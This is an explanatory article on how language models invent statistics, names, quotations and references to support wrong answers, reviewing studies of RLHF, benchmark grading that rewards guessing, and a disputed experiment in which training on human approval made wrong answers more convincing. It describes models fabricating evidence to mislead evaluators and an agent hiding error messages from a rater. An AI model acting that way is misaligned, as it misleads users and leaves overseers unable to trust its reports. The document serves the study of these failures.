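# Fabricated specifics: how language models invent statistics, names and quotations to support wrong answers

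## What counts as a fabricated specific

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting likely continuations. Some of their wrong answers include a statistic, name, date, mechanism, reference or quotation that does not exist. A *fabricated specific* is a detail that the model made up and that is concrete enough for someone to check.

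Take an imaginary case. A town council tries out a cheaper bus fare for six months, and its report contains the sentence "Ridership rose slightly in spring, but we cannot attribute the rise to the fare." A resident asks an assistant whether the cheaper fare brought in passengers and gets this reply:

> Yes. The lower fare raised ridership by 34%. Dr Helena Marwick, the transport economist who evaluated the trial, called the effect "unusually clear", and the council's own report concludes: "Ridership rose in spring, and we attribute the rise to the fare."

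The "yes" is wrong, or at least the council found no grounds for it. The 34% figure is invented. Dr Marwick is an invented expert, so the words "unusually clear" are invented too. The last sentence is an *altered quotation*, which is a quotation whose wording differs from the source. The council wrote most of it, but leaving out "slightly" and "cannot" reverses the finding. A reply that ridership "went up a lot" would have been just as wrong, but would have given the reader nothing to look up.

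*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar real case, in which a model defends the wrong option in a multiple-choice question about open-access journals. One of the model's supposed quotations credits "Robert Kiley and colleagues" with a 2008 estimate that open access would add $25.8 million a year to Australia's GDP. Wen and colleagues class the statistical evidence as fabricated. The person judging the answer wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

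### Varieties of fabrication

In mid-2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, had evaluators at 22 media organizations review more than 3,000 answers AI assistants gave to news questions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) sorts the errors by kind.

Some details were entirely invented. When asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave one quotation attributed to the Unite union and another attributed to the city council. Neither appears in the sources cited for it, and one was under the heading "Key quotes". ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", but neither the article nor the policy exists.

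Some fabricated specifics are real details that the model has altered. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as speaking of a "stupid trade war", when his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." That change kept most of the meaning but shifted the tone. In an answer about Turkey, Perplexity changed the meaning of a line from the European Parliament when it replaced "are not up for negotiation", a description of the membership criteria, with "remain unmet". Models also alter numbers and names. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the ways a citation can misreport its source, with separate categories for a changed number (30% of participants becomes 50%), a changed name and a reversed finding.

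A model can also fabricate a specific by attributing an accurate detail to the wrong person. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, described her country's minerals deal as "balanced and fair". ChatGPT attributed the words to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the article it cited named her correctly.

A fabricated specific can also be a finding attributed to a real source that doesn't contain it. In April 2026 Claude summarized a research paper for Illingworth, who had co-written it, and claimed that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poems from community workshops in Manchester and Bristol, and it contains nothing about memory and no 27% figure. Illingworth caught the error only through being a co-author, according to *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026). Illingworth's impression, as one user, is that non-existent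 references have almost disappeared and that overclaiming from real sources is now the usual problem. If that is true more widely, it is only partly good news, because a search for the title would have found a real paper. Liu and colleagues regard this kind of error as harder to detect automatically than a non-existent reference, because someone or something has to compare the claim with the text.

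Fabricated references are hard to count because a reference has several parts and any of them can be false. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of 100 fabricated citations at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, separates citations that overlap with no real work from those that blend real and invented elements, such as a correct venue with a wrong year. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a wrong year or venue as a metadata error and counts the reference as real, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated because no such work exists. A reference with only the year wrong would therefore count as fabricated under the first rule but not the second, so comparing rates of "fabricated references" across studies tells us little without checking the rules each one used.

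Lawyers draw similar distinctions. Charlotin's database of court cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, separates fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

### True details that mislead

An answer can be badly misleading without containing a fabricated specific. One answer in the broadcasters' study stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024. Both numbers come from the source, but the answer left out that only 29 of the events had enough data for a verdict. Climate change had intensified 86% of those 29 events, whereas 25 of 219 is 11%.

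*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *paltering* for "literally true statements intended to mislead" and distinguishes it from the *unverified claim*, an assertion with no evidence behind it. Its example of paltering is citing a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. The definition depends on intent, which a reader can't determine from the sentence alone. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, so an invented quotation and a real citation used out of context belong to different categories. The paper reviews 50 benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. All 50 tested fabrication but three touched on pragmatic distortion, so a model could do well on nearly all of them and still use true facts misleadingly.

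The two faults also need different checks. Wen and colleagues found models using genuine fragments of a passage to support a wrong answer, which made the answer hard to judge even for evaluators who went back to the passage. *Quote verification*, an automatic check that quoted words occur in the source, would not flag such a fragment.

### With a document and without one

The bus answer is easy to check against the council's report. A search for "attribute" brings up the word "cannot", and a search for "34" brings up nothing. An answer meant to rest on a given document is a *source-grounded answer*. Without the report, a reader would have to find out whether any fare trial anywhere has raised ridership by 34%, and whether there is a transport economist called Helena Marwick. A single hit would establish that she exists, but she could still exist even if many searches failed to find her.

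*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *Intrinsic hallucination* is output inconsistent with the text the user supplied, which people can generally check. *Extrinsic hallucination* is output inconsistent with the model's training data, and it is harder to check because the truth "could be anywhere in the training data". Neither is the same as factual error. A model whose training stopped in September 2023 may name the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics, which is out of date but not invented. Conversely, if a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and asks what the document says, the answer "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts the document. Comparing output with a source therefore detects departures from the source, which are usually but not always false.

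Naboulsi's figures suggest how hard it is to classify a reference that a search can't find. Twelve language models produced 40,840 references, and software searched for each one in scholarly and legal databases. It classified 21.7% as real, 42.9% as fabricated and 35.4% as unverifiable. On a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the software's classifications were correct only 46% of the time, in part because it could not distinguish nonexistent works from works the databases don't cover. The scholarly indexes, for instance, omit American case law. Naboulsi then passed the doubtful references to a language model with web search. In such a study, "unverifiable" reflects the limits of the search more than whether the reference is real, and counting unverifiable references as fabricated inflates the fabrication rate.

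Even with the source in front of them, people can disagree about whether a citation is wrong and in what way. Liu and colleagues gave two annotators the relevant passages and had them independently sort citations into nine kinds of error or "correct". Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.76 on one sample of 15 and 0.63 on another of 49. A changed number, such as 30% becoming 50%, is easy to spot, but it takes judgement to decide whether a sentence about "social media" stretches a finding about Twitter too far.

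### Training on approval

Much of the argument about why models fabricate concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a way of training a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It begins with a model that can already follow instructions and has three steps:

1. People rate the model's answers, often by picking the better of two.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those ratings. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number.
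3. The first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Where raters choose between two answers, developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only the difference between the two scores, r(A) and r(B), matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

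Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the resulting score "at best a proxy objective". A model that trains against it for too long or too hard can keep raising its score without improving, so developers also limit how far the model moves from its starting point. RLHF is now one of several training stages, along with training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

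Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. *True correctness* (R*) is whether the answer is right. *Human approval* (R^human) is whether a person, usually short of time, judges it right. The *training reward* (R^train) is the automatic score used in place of human approval during training, since asking a person about every answer would cost too much.

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows all three at once. A program was truly correct if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. It had human approval if a student with ten minutes to examine it judged it correct. It earned the training reward if it passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests of their own. The training reward correlated more strongly with the students' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

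The *evaluator false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accept as correct. If they see 100 wrong answers and accept 41, the rate is 41%. Their judgments of right answers do not affect it. If they also see 100 right answers and accept 80, they have approved 121 of 200 answers (60.5%) and misjudged 61 (30.5%), but their false positive rate is still 41%.

Wen and colleagues found that evaluators accepted 41.0% of a question-answering model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it, counting only questions that both versions got wrong. The cause of that rise is in dispute. The rates don't show why an evaluator accepted a wrong answer. The reason might be an invented statistic, a smooth argument, or a limit of three minutes on a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

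### How often, how convincing, and whether the model knows

Counting false details measures how often a model fabricates, but not how convincing the fabrications are. That depends on what people accept, and either can change without the other. Naboulsi counted nonexistent references without asking whether readers would have believed them. Wen and colleagues observed that their question-answering model tended to fabricate evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer; afterward, evaluators found them more persuasive. This observation comes from reading answers and evaluators' comments, so it does not show whether the number of fabrications changed.

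A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a model fabricates specifics in 40 out of 100 answers, and readers believe four of those answers. Its successor fabricates specifics in only 10 out of 100, but readers believe six. The rate of fabrication has fallen by three quarters, but the number of answers that mislead readers has risen from four to six.

The wording of a false claim doesn't show whether the model knew it was false, because different processes can produce the same sentence. Shi and colleagues imagine an assistant telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have no accurate information and fill the gap with something plausible, which is *confabulation*. It may have mixed or negative evidence but have learned in training that agreeing with the user earns reward. Or it may be misleading the user to serve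 a goal, such as keeping them engaged, which would be *strategic fabrication*. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the model's incentives and see whether the claim changes too, or examine its reasoning and internal states.

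## Why reward for approval could favour invented detail

If the raters whose approval drives RLHF like specific answers and seldom check the details, training could favour invented details. This is a prediction based on incentives, and only experiments can show whether it holds in real training.

### A break-even checking rate

Suppose raters approve the plain answer "Yes, the cheaper fare raised ridership" half the time. Adding an invented figure of 34% raises approval to 60% when raters don't check it, but a rater who finds no such figure in the council's report never approves. These numbers are illustrative.

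Let g be the approval that an unchecked invention gains (0.10 here), L the approval that it loses when a rater catches it (0.50), and c the probability that a rater checks. On average, the invention changes approval by

(1 − c)g − cL

Inventing pays when (1 − c)g > cL, which rearranges to

c < g / (g + L)

With these numbers, an invented figure raises average approval if raters check fewer than one detail in six (0.10 / 0.60). This is true even though getting caught loses five times as much approval as the invention gains when it isn't checked. If raters check one detail in ten, the invented figure raises approval by four percentage points on average. If they check three in ten, it lowers approval by eight points.

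If answers with invented figures score higher on average, training will make them more common. This does not require the model to work out that invented figures raise its score, or to represent the figures as false.

The reward model can weaken the deterrent further, because an invented figure can look exactly like a real one. If the reward model can't distinguish them, it gives both the same average score, which spreads the raters' penalty for inventions over true details too. If half the details they saw were true, raters would have to check a third of all details, rather than a sixth, to remove the reward for inventing.

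Naboulsi built a preference model that saw only surface features of citations, such as their number, and not whether the cited works existed. In 86% of pairs, it preferred a fully trained model's answer to one from the same model before that training, mostly because the trained model cited more sources. A judge who counts sources without opening them would therefore reward extra citations even if they were invented, but real reward models see much more than citation counts.

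### Changing the assumptions

The calculation so far compares an invented detail with no detail. If the model has a true detail that raters like just as much, the true one earns more reward at any checking rate above zero, because checking does not count against it. An invented detail then earns more only if it is more impressive. If the true detail gains 0.06 and the invented one 0.10, the threshold falls from one in six to one in fifteen. But there are often few true details that support a wrong answer. The council could not attribute any rise to the fare, so its report contains no genuine figure for the effect. The pressure to invent should therefore be greatest when the answer is wrong, although the model might use a true but misleading fact instead.

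Raters who can't see the source are easier to fool because fewer of their checks would expose an invention, and c should count only the checks that would. A search for Dr Helena Marwick that found nothing, for instance, would not count. If raters look up half of all details but a search exposes an invention only one time in four, the effective checking rate is 12.5%, which is below one in six.

How raters treat "I don't know" matters even more. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the fare worked, and raters never approve "I don't know". An invented answer that wins 60% approval when unchecked now gains 0.60 and loses nothing when checked, so inventing earns more approval on average unless raters check every time. If raters approve "I don't know" 30% of the time, g and L are both 0.30 and the threshold drops to checking half the answers.

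This prediction can be tested. Fabrication should become more common when sources are hard to reach and when raters punish admissions of ignorance, and less common when raters check more. The values of g, L and c for real raters have to be measured.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result about RLHF in which raters see only part of what a system did. For instance, a ChatGPT user may rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model read.

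Their main example is an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages during the installation. If the log is blank, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, they prefer a blank log to a visible error, so RLHF rewards hiding errors. In simulations with an artificial rater, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted. The rater's suspicion plays the same role here as checking does in the break-even calculation.

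The general version compares two averages. Let G be the true value of what happened. The rater sees only some of it, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the outcome by its expected value under that belief, G_obs. For a *policy* π, meaning a way of behaving, J(π) is the average of G and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs. Ordinary RLHF treats the rater as having seen everything, so it favours the policy with the highest J_obs, the one that looks best. The difference between the two averages is

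J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates outcomes and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than those of a reference policy. In the theorem, the reference is the policy that is truly best. The definition does not involve intent. The other failure is *overjustification*, in which a policy reduces underestimation but actually performs worse than the reference. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

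The theorem applies when the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The best-looking policy must then show at least one of the two failures. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the gap between its J_obs and J is wider, and that gap can widen only if E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) makes the same point, that a worse policy can look optimal only if errors in the evaluation favour it by enough to offset its loss in true value. The theorem does not require the failure to be deceptive inflation.

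The result also assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, that raters choose between outcomes by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to their beliefs, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best-scoring policy. If the rater knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear.

The theorem's most important condition for fabricated specifics is that the rater's observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the system's actions. Lang and colleagues exclude cases such as an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. An invented statistic is such a case. The theorem covers a system that hides an error message, and it supports the prediction about invented detail only by analogy. Someone could extend it by treating the answer as the visible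 part of the world and the source as the hidden part, but the result would depend on what they assume raters believe when they read "34%".

*RLHS* (2025) makes a different criticism of the analysis's scope, that it counts the user's benefit only during the interaction. This matters for L because a councillor who approves the bus answer on Monday and repeats the 34% figure at a meeting on Friday may face serious consequences after the rating has been recorded. Not every way of learning from people creates this incentive. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) models a system that shares the person's goal without knowing exactly what it is, and gives an example in which revealing error messages is the best policy.

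### Grading that rewards guessing

Scoring could also encourage fabrication without any human rater. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who bluff in exams. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right does better by guessing. A vague guess such as "Sometime in autumn" can't win the point for a question about a date, so the model has to give a specific one, such as "September 30".

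If p is the probability that a guess is right and k is the number of points lost for an error, the expected scores are

Guess: p − (1 − p)k  
"I don't know": 0

Guessing pays when p > k / (1 + k). Without a penalty, that means whenever p is above zero.

| Points lost for an error | Guess, 20% likely to be right | Guess, 80% likely to be right | "I don't know" | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
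| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 90% |

This is another form of the break-even calculation. Inventing detail raises the expected reward when the chance of escaping a check, 1 − c, is greater than L / (g + L). With g = 1 and L = k, the threshold is k / (1 + k). Unlike a grader with an answer key, however, a rater who doesn't check also rewards wrong answers.

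*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that guessing always beats abstaining on multiple-choice questions, where even a blind guess has a fair chance of being right, but that on open questions guessing is better only if the model has some information better than noise.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests. Under its scoring guide, an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

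*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but subtracting a point for each error gives it −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When the instructions said to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

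Kalai and colleagues also had four leading models generate two answers to each question and abstain if the answers disagreed. With ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy, GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. When the question included a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the method improved every model's score, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. So a developer who chooses models by accuracy has a reason to reject a method that reduces fabrication. The experiment did not retrain any model, though, so it can't show how much of today's fabrication comes from past grading.

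*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for abstaining during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. Adjusting the reward for "I don't know" can therefore change how often a model gives false answers, with no human approval involved.

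Grading against an answer key can explain why a model would guess a date, but not why it would add an invented economist with an invented quotation, because the key rewards only the answer. Using language models as graders may partly explain the added detail, since they sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. Still, reward for sounding convincing would more naturally produce invented support than reward for matching a key would.

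### Objections, and the problem of cause

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that fabrication comes from the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. In their view, a transformer continues patterns of text and cannot detect when it lacks the facts. It can learn to produce the words "I don't know" but not when to use them, so new grading rules will not solve the problem. They propose an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks the answer if a claim fails.

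Part of this is common ground. Kalai and colleagues also hold that fabrication begins before any grading, in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that its training text lacks, and it has 364 wrong dates to choose from. They show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of them wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Their proof does not depend on the transformer design. (It explains invented references less well, since publications tend to appear in many places. For those, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is simply a less reliable store of titles than a database.)

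The disagreement is over whether incentives can change what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered under the ordinary prompt and 1.5% when told to guess, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer under the ordinary prompt, but on only 22% when it answered nearly all of them, so its abstentions were imperfect but far from random. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can't tell when abstaining is appropriate. Ackermann and Emanuilov's experiments show that an outside checker can prevent false answers, but they don't show that nothing else can reduce them.

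Web search doesn't solve the problem either, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails, as Kalai and colleagues point out. They also note that RLHF has reduced some false claims, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This is consistent with the break-even inequality, because raters can recognize a familiar falsehood without looking it up, which makes the effective checking rate high for these claims but not for obscure statistics.

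Pretraining and right-or-wrong grading can both produce fabricated specifics, so finding them in a model trained with RLHF does not show that reward for approval caused them. Naboulsi tried to distinguish inability from incentive by asking for citations on topics where real sources exist but are obscure. Naboulsi reasoned that if training rewards fabrication, it should increase fabrication most on those topics. Instead, fabrication rose on all topics, and in the larger set of 15 models it rose less steeply for obscure sources than for well-known ones. Naboulsi's answer to whether reward produces fake citations is "possibly, but not proven", because the models could have been following an instruction to cite sources. To settle the question, researchers would need to change the reward during training, or at least compare the same model before and after training on approval, as Wen and colleagues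 did.

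## The experiment on human approval training and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues presented their before-and-after comparison at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and concluded that a standard form of RLHF had made a model better at convincing people of wrong answers without making it better at the task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment, found problems in its code and reran part of it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that bugs may account for much of the result. Both groups accept that training on approval could teach a model to mislead, but they disagree about whether this experiment shows it happening under ordinary conditions.

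### How Wen and colleagues trained the model

The questions came from *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension test by Pang, Parrish and colleagues. The question writers read the full passages, which average about 5,000 tokens. Several other people then answered each question with no time limit, and the majority answer, counting the writer's own, became the answer key. They also named the most tempting wrong option. Wen and colleagues kept that option and the correct one and dropped the other two, so blind guessing would be right half the time.

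Wen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, to imitate 531 human-written answers, each with an argument, from a study of debate. The resulting model was the starting point for two separate RLHF runs, each with its own reward model. The *task-specific* reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, where some of the arguments were written by people and some by GPT-4. The *general* reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a request to two models and pick the better reply. In both runs, the reward model scored the chosen option and the argument for it together.

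### How people judged the answers

Wen and colleagues hired 45 evaluators through Upwork, a freelancing site, and gave each ten practice arguments. They dropped evaluators with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining 35 were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For each question, they had three minutes with the passage, the two options, and the model's answer and argument. They didn't know whether the answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

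Three minutes is a short time for these passages. Pang and colleagues designed the questions so that skimming would not be enough to answer them, and people working under time pressure could answer only about half.

Evaluators could say they were certain of either option, leaned towards it, or were unsure. Wen and colleagues counted a verdict as approval only if the evaluator leaned towards the model's answer or was certain of it, so "unsure" counted as rejection. Some of the rise in approval may therefore come from evaluators who would otherwise have been unsure, rather than from those who would have spotted the error.

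Each comparison used 250 questions. On 200 of them, the starting model and the RLHF model were either both right or both wrong, split about evenly. On the other 50, only one model was right. Wen and colleagues reweighted the results to reflect how often each case occurs. The false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so each was calculated from roughly a hundred questions.

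| Evaluators' judgments | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| False positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The model's own accuracy hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The starting model is the same in both columns, so the difference between 41.0% and 46.7% roughly shows how much these figures vary with the questions and evaluators. The rises of 24.1 and 23.5 points are much larger.

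The same figures give a rough estimate of how acceptance of right and wrong answers changed, if we assume that half the model's answers were right both before and after training. The change in approval plus the change in error is the change in how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, and the change in approval minus the change in error is the change for right answers. With the task-specific reward model, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 22 points, while acceptance of right answers fell by about 10. With the general reward model, acceptance rose by about 17 points for wrong answers and 2 points for right ones. The model therefore became more persuasive mostly or entirely on wrong answers, and Wen and colleagues don't explain why.

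The rise in errors is unlikely to be due to chance or laziness. Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators with the task-specific reward model and for 76% with the general one. In each case, a statistical test put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at 0.003. The evaluators also used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. After RLHF, they said they were certain of more wrong answers.

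Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether it chose the correct option. On 160 of the original 250 questions, accuracy rose, and evaluators' false positive rate increased much less than it had with the reward models. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit human weaknesses because the ordinary rewards were flawed.

The control shows that reinforcement learning on these questions doesn't have to make wrong answers much more convincing. But the perfect reward didn't depend on the argument, and evaluators often found the resulting arguments weak and said they were unsure. The control didn't test a reward model that scored arguments after comparing them with the passage, which might have had a different effect.

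In the programming experiment, RLHF raised approval by 14.3 points and the false positive rate from 29.6% to 47.9%, again with little gain in correctness. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass evaluators' tests. A probe of the model's internal states detected these programs little better than chance.

### What the study found about fabrication

Wen and colleagues observed that invented evidence became more convincing after RLHF, based on examples such as two answers about someone called Park. The starting model and the RLHF model both invented support for the same wrong option. An evaluator objected that the starting model's evidence did not support the option, but an evaluator approved the RLHF model's evidence because it "directly states that Park's disguise was so good".

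Wen and colleagues do not report how many details either model invented. At least the invented quotations would have been fairly easy to count, because the model often put its quotations between tags and a short program could have searched the passage for each one.

They also do not measure how much of the rise in false positives came from invented evidence. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The RLHF model argued consistently for one option. Its faulty reasoning was also harder to spot, for example when a plausible chain of causes contained one false link. Evaluators might have accepted more wrong answers for these reasons even if the invented evidence had not changed.

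### The open-access example

Wen and colleagues illustrate fabrication with the open-access answer that credits "Robert Kiley and colleagues" with an estimate for Australia. The question is what redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which are free to read, would do. The options are (A) that it could improve the publications overall and (B) that it would increase publishers' funds. Both models chose the wrong answer, B. The starting model's answer was a general argument that publishers would have more money to invest, while the RLHF model's answer included two long quotations.

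The passage is probably chapter 7 of Suber's 2012 book *Open Access*. Wen and colleagues don't name the source, but the chapter discusses redirecting money to open-access journals, and its opening matches the first quotation nearly word for word. QuALITY's data files record the title and author of every passage, so looking up the question there would confirm the match.

If the passage is Suber's chapter, the first quotation is genuine. It reports a study that put the benefit of open access at $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy and $16 billion for the US. That study exists. Houghton and Sheehan (2006), in *The Economic Impact of Enhanced Access to Research Findings*, estimated what countries would gain if open access made research findings easier to reach and research itself more efficient. Their figures for the two countries assume a 50% social return on research spending and a 5% improvement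 in both access and efficiency. The improvements compound, so

annual gain = research spending × 0.50 × (1.05² − 1)

The quotation's figures of $1.7 billion and $16 billion are calculated from research spending of $33.7 billion in the UK and $312.5 billion in the US. Houghton and Sheehan present the quoted figures as rough indications of scale.

The second quotation, with the Kiley estimate, is not in the chapter. Suber's next sentence is about Australia, but it describes a different study, which found that the benefits of open access to publicly funded research were 51 times the costs. Downes quotes the same ratio in *Research Communication Costs In Australia*, from results that assume a national system of online archives costing A$10 million a year.

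The invented numbers are also inconsistent with each other. If $25.8 million were 0.03% of Australia's GDP, that GDP would be $86 billion, less than a tenth of its actual size in 2008. Houghton and Sheehan's formula gives Australia a gain of $492 million on the assumptions they used for the UK and the US. Even on their least favourable assumptions, the gain from the country's total research spending is $48 million.

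| Content of the quoted text | In Suber's chapter? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers object that nobody can pay for open access | Yes, in nearly the same words | Real |
| Houghton and Sheehan's figures for the UK and US | Yes, in nearly the same words | Real, and they match the study |
| Kiley's 2008 estimate of $25.8 million a year for Australia | No | Invented quotation |
| The benefit would be much higher if open access raised research spending | No | Invented quotation |
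| Australian government research spending of $10.3 billion in 2008 | No | Invented quotation, but the figure itself could be right |

The chapter shows only that the sentences attributed to the passage aren't there. Someone called Robert Kiley may still have published an estimate for Australia. The $10.3 billion figure is also uncertain. Houghton and Sheehan put Australia's total research spending in about 2003 at $9.6 billion, including $1.9 billion of government expenditure, so $10.3 billion looks more like a total than a government budget.

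Wen and colleagues are therefore right that the Australian statistics were fabricated, but wrong about the British and American ones. The genuine quotation doesn't support option B, because the gains it describes go to national economies rather than to publishers. Suber lists higher quality among the benefits that publishers may seek by converting their journals, and describes a plan to redirect subscription money that would lower the total cost to institutions. Both points favour A. The evaluator who approved the answer mentioned its statistics without saying which ones, so it is unclear whether the invented ones were persuasive.

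Another of Wen and colleagues' examples seems to contain a fabricated quotation that they don't mention. The example compares the two models' faulty reasoning about hybrid journals, which make some articles free to read and charge for others. The starting model quotes a statement that the average fee for authors is about $1,300, while the RLHF model quotes nothing. Suber's chapter discusses hybrid journals and their fees but doesn't contain that statement or give an average. If the passage in the example is the same chapter, readers who rely on Wen and colleagues' labels to sort these examples would undercount the fabrications.

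### What the model and the reward model could see

Chandna and colleagues became suspicious when they trained models with the original code. Each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the passages, which the code cut to 482 tokens each during RLHF, about a tenth of their average length. Llama-2-7B can take in 4,096 tokens, which is too few for the full passages but enough for far more of each. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o judged that it didn't for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. These are a model's judgments, but GPT-4o picked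 the correct option from the full text more than 90% of the time, so it could evidently follow the passages.

The open-access question shows what such a cut could do. The first 482 tokens of Suber's chapter cover roughly two pages. They include the genuine quotation about the British and American economies and probably the real Australian statistic as well. The discussion of redirecting money comes about twelve pages into the chapter. If the model saw only the opening when it wrote its answer, it had something to quote but no way to read the part that decides between A and B. (It could also have learned the opening by heart in pretraining.)

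The other problem was that neither the task-specific nor the general reward model received any of the passage when scoring answers. They received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could not distinguish a genuine quotation from a well-made fake. In the break-even calculation, this is a checking rate of zero, at which any invention that raises the score is worth making. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had more information, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

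The missing text may also help explain why the model invented evidence even before RLHF. The starting model had learned by imitating people who argued about these passages. If those people quoted parts that the model could not see, imitation alone would have taught it to produce quotations that were not in the text it had.

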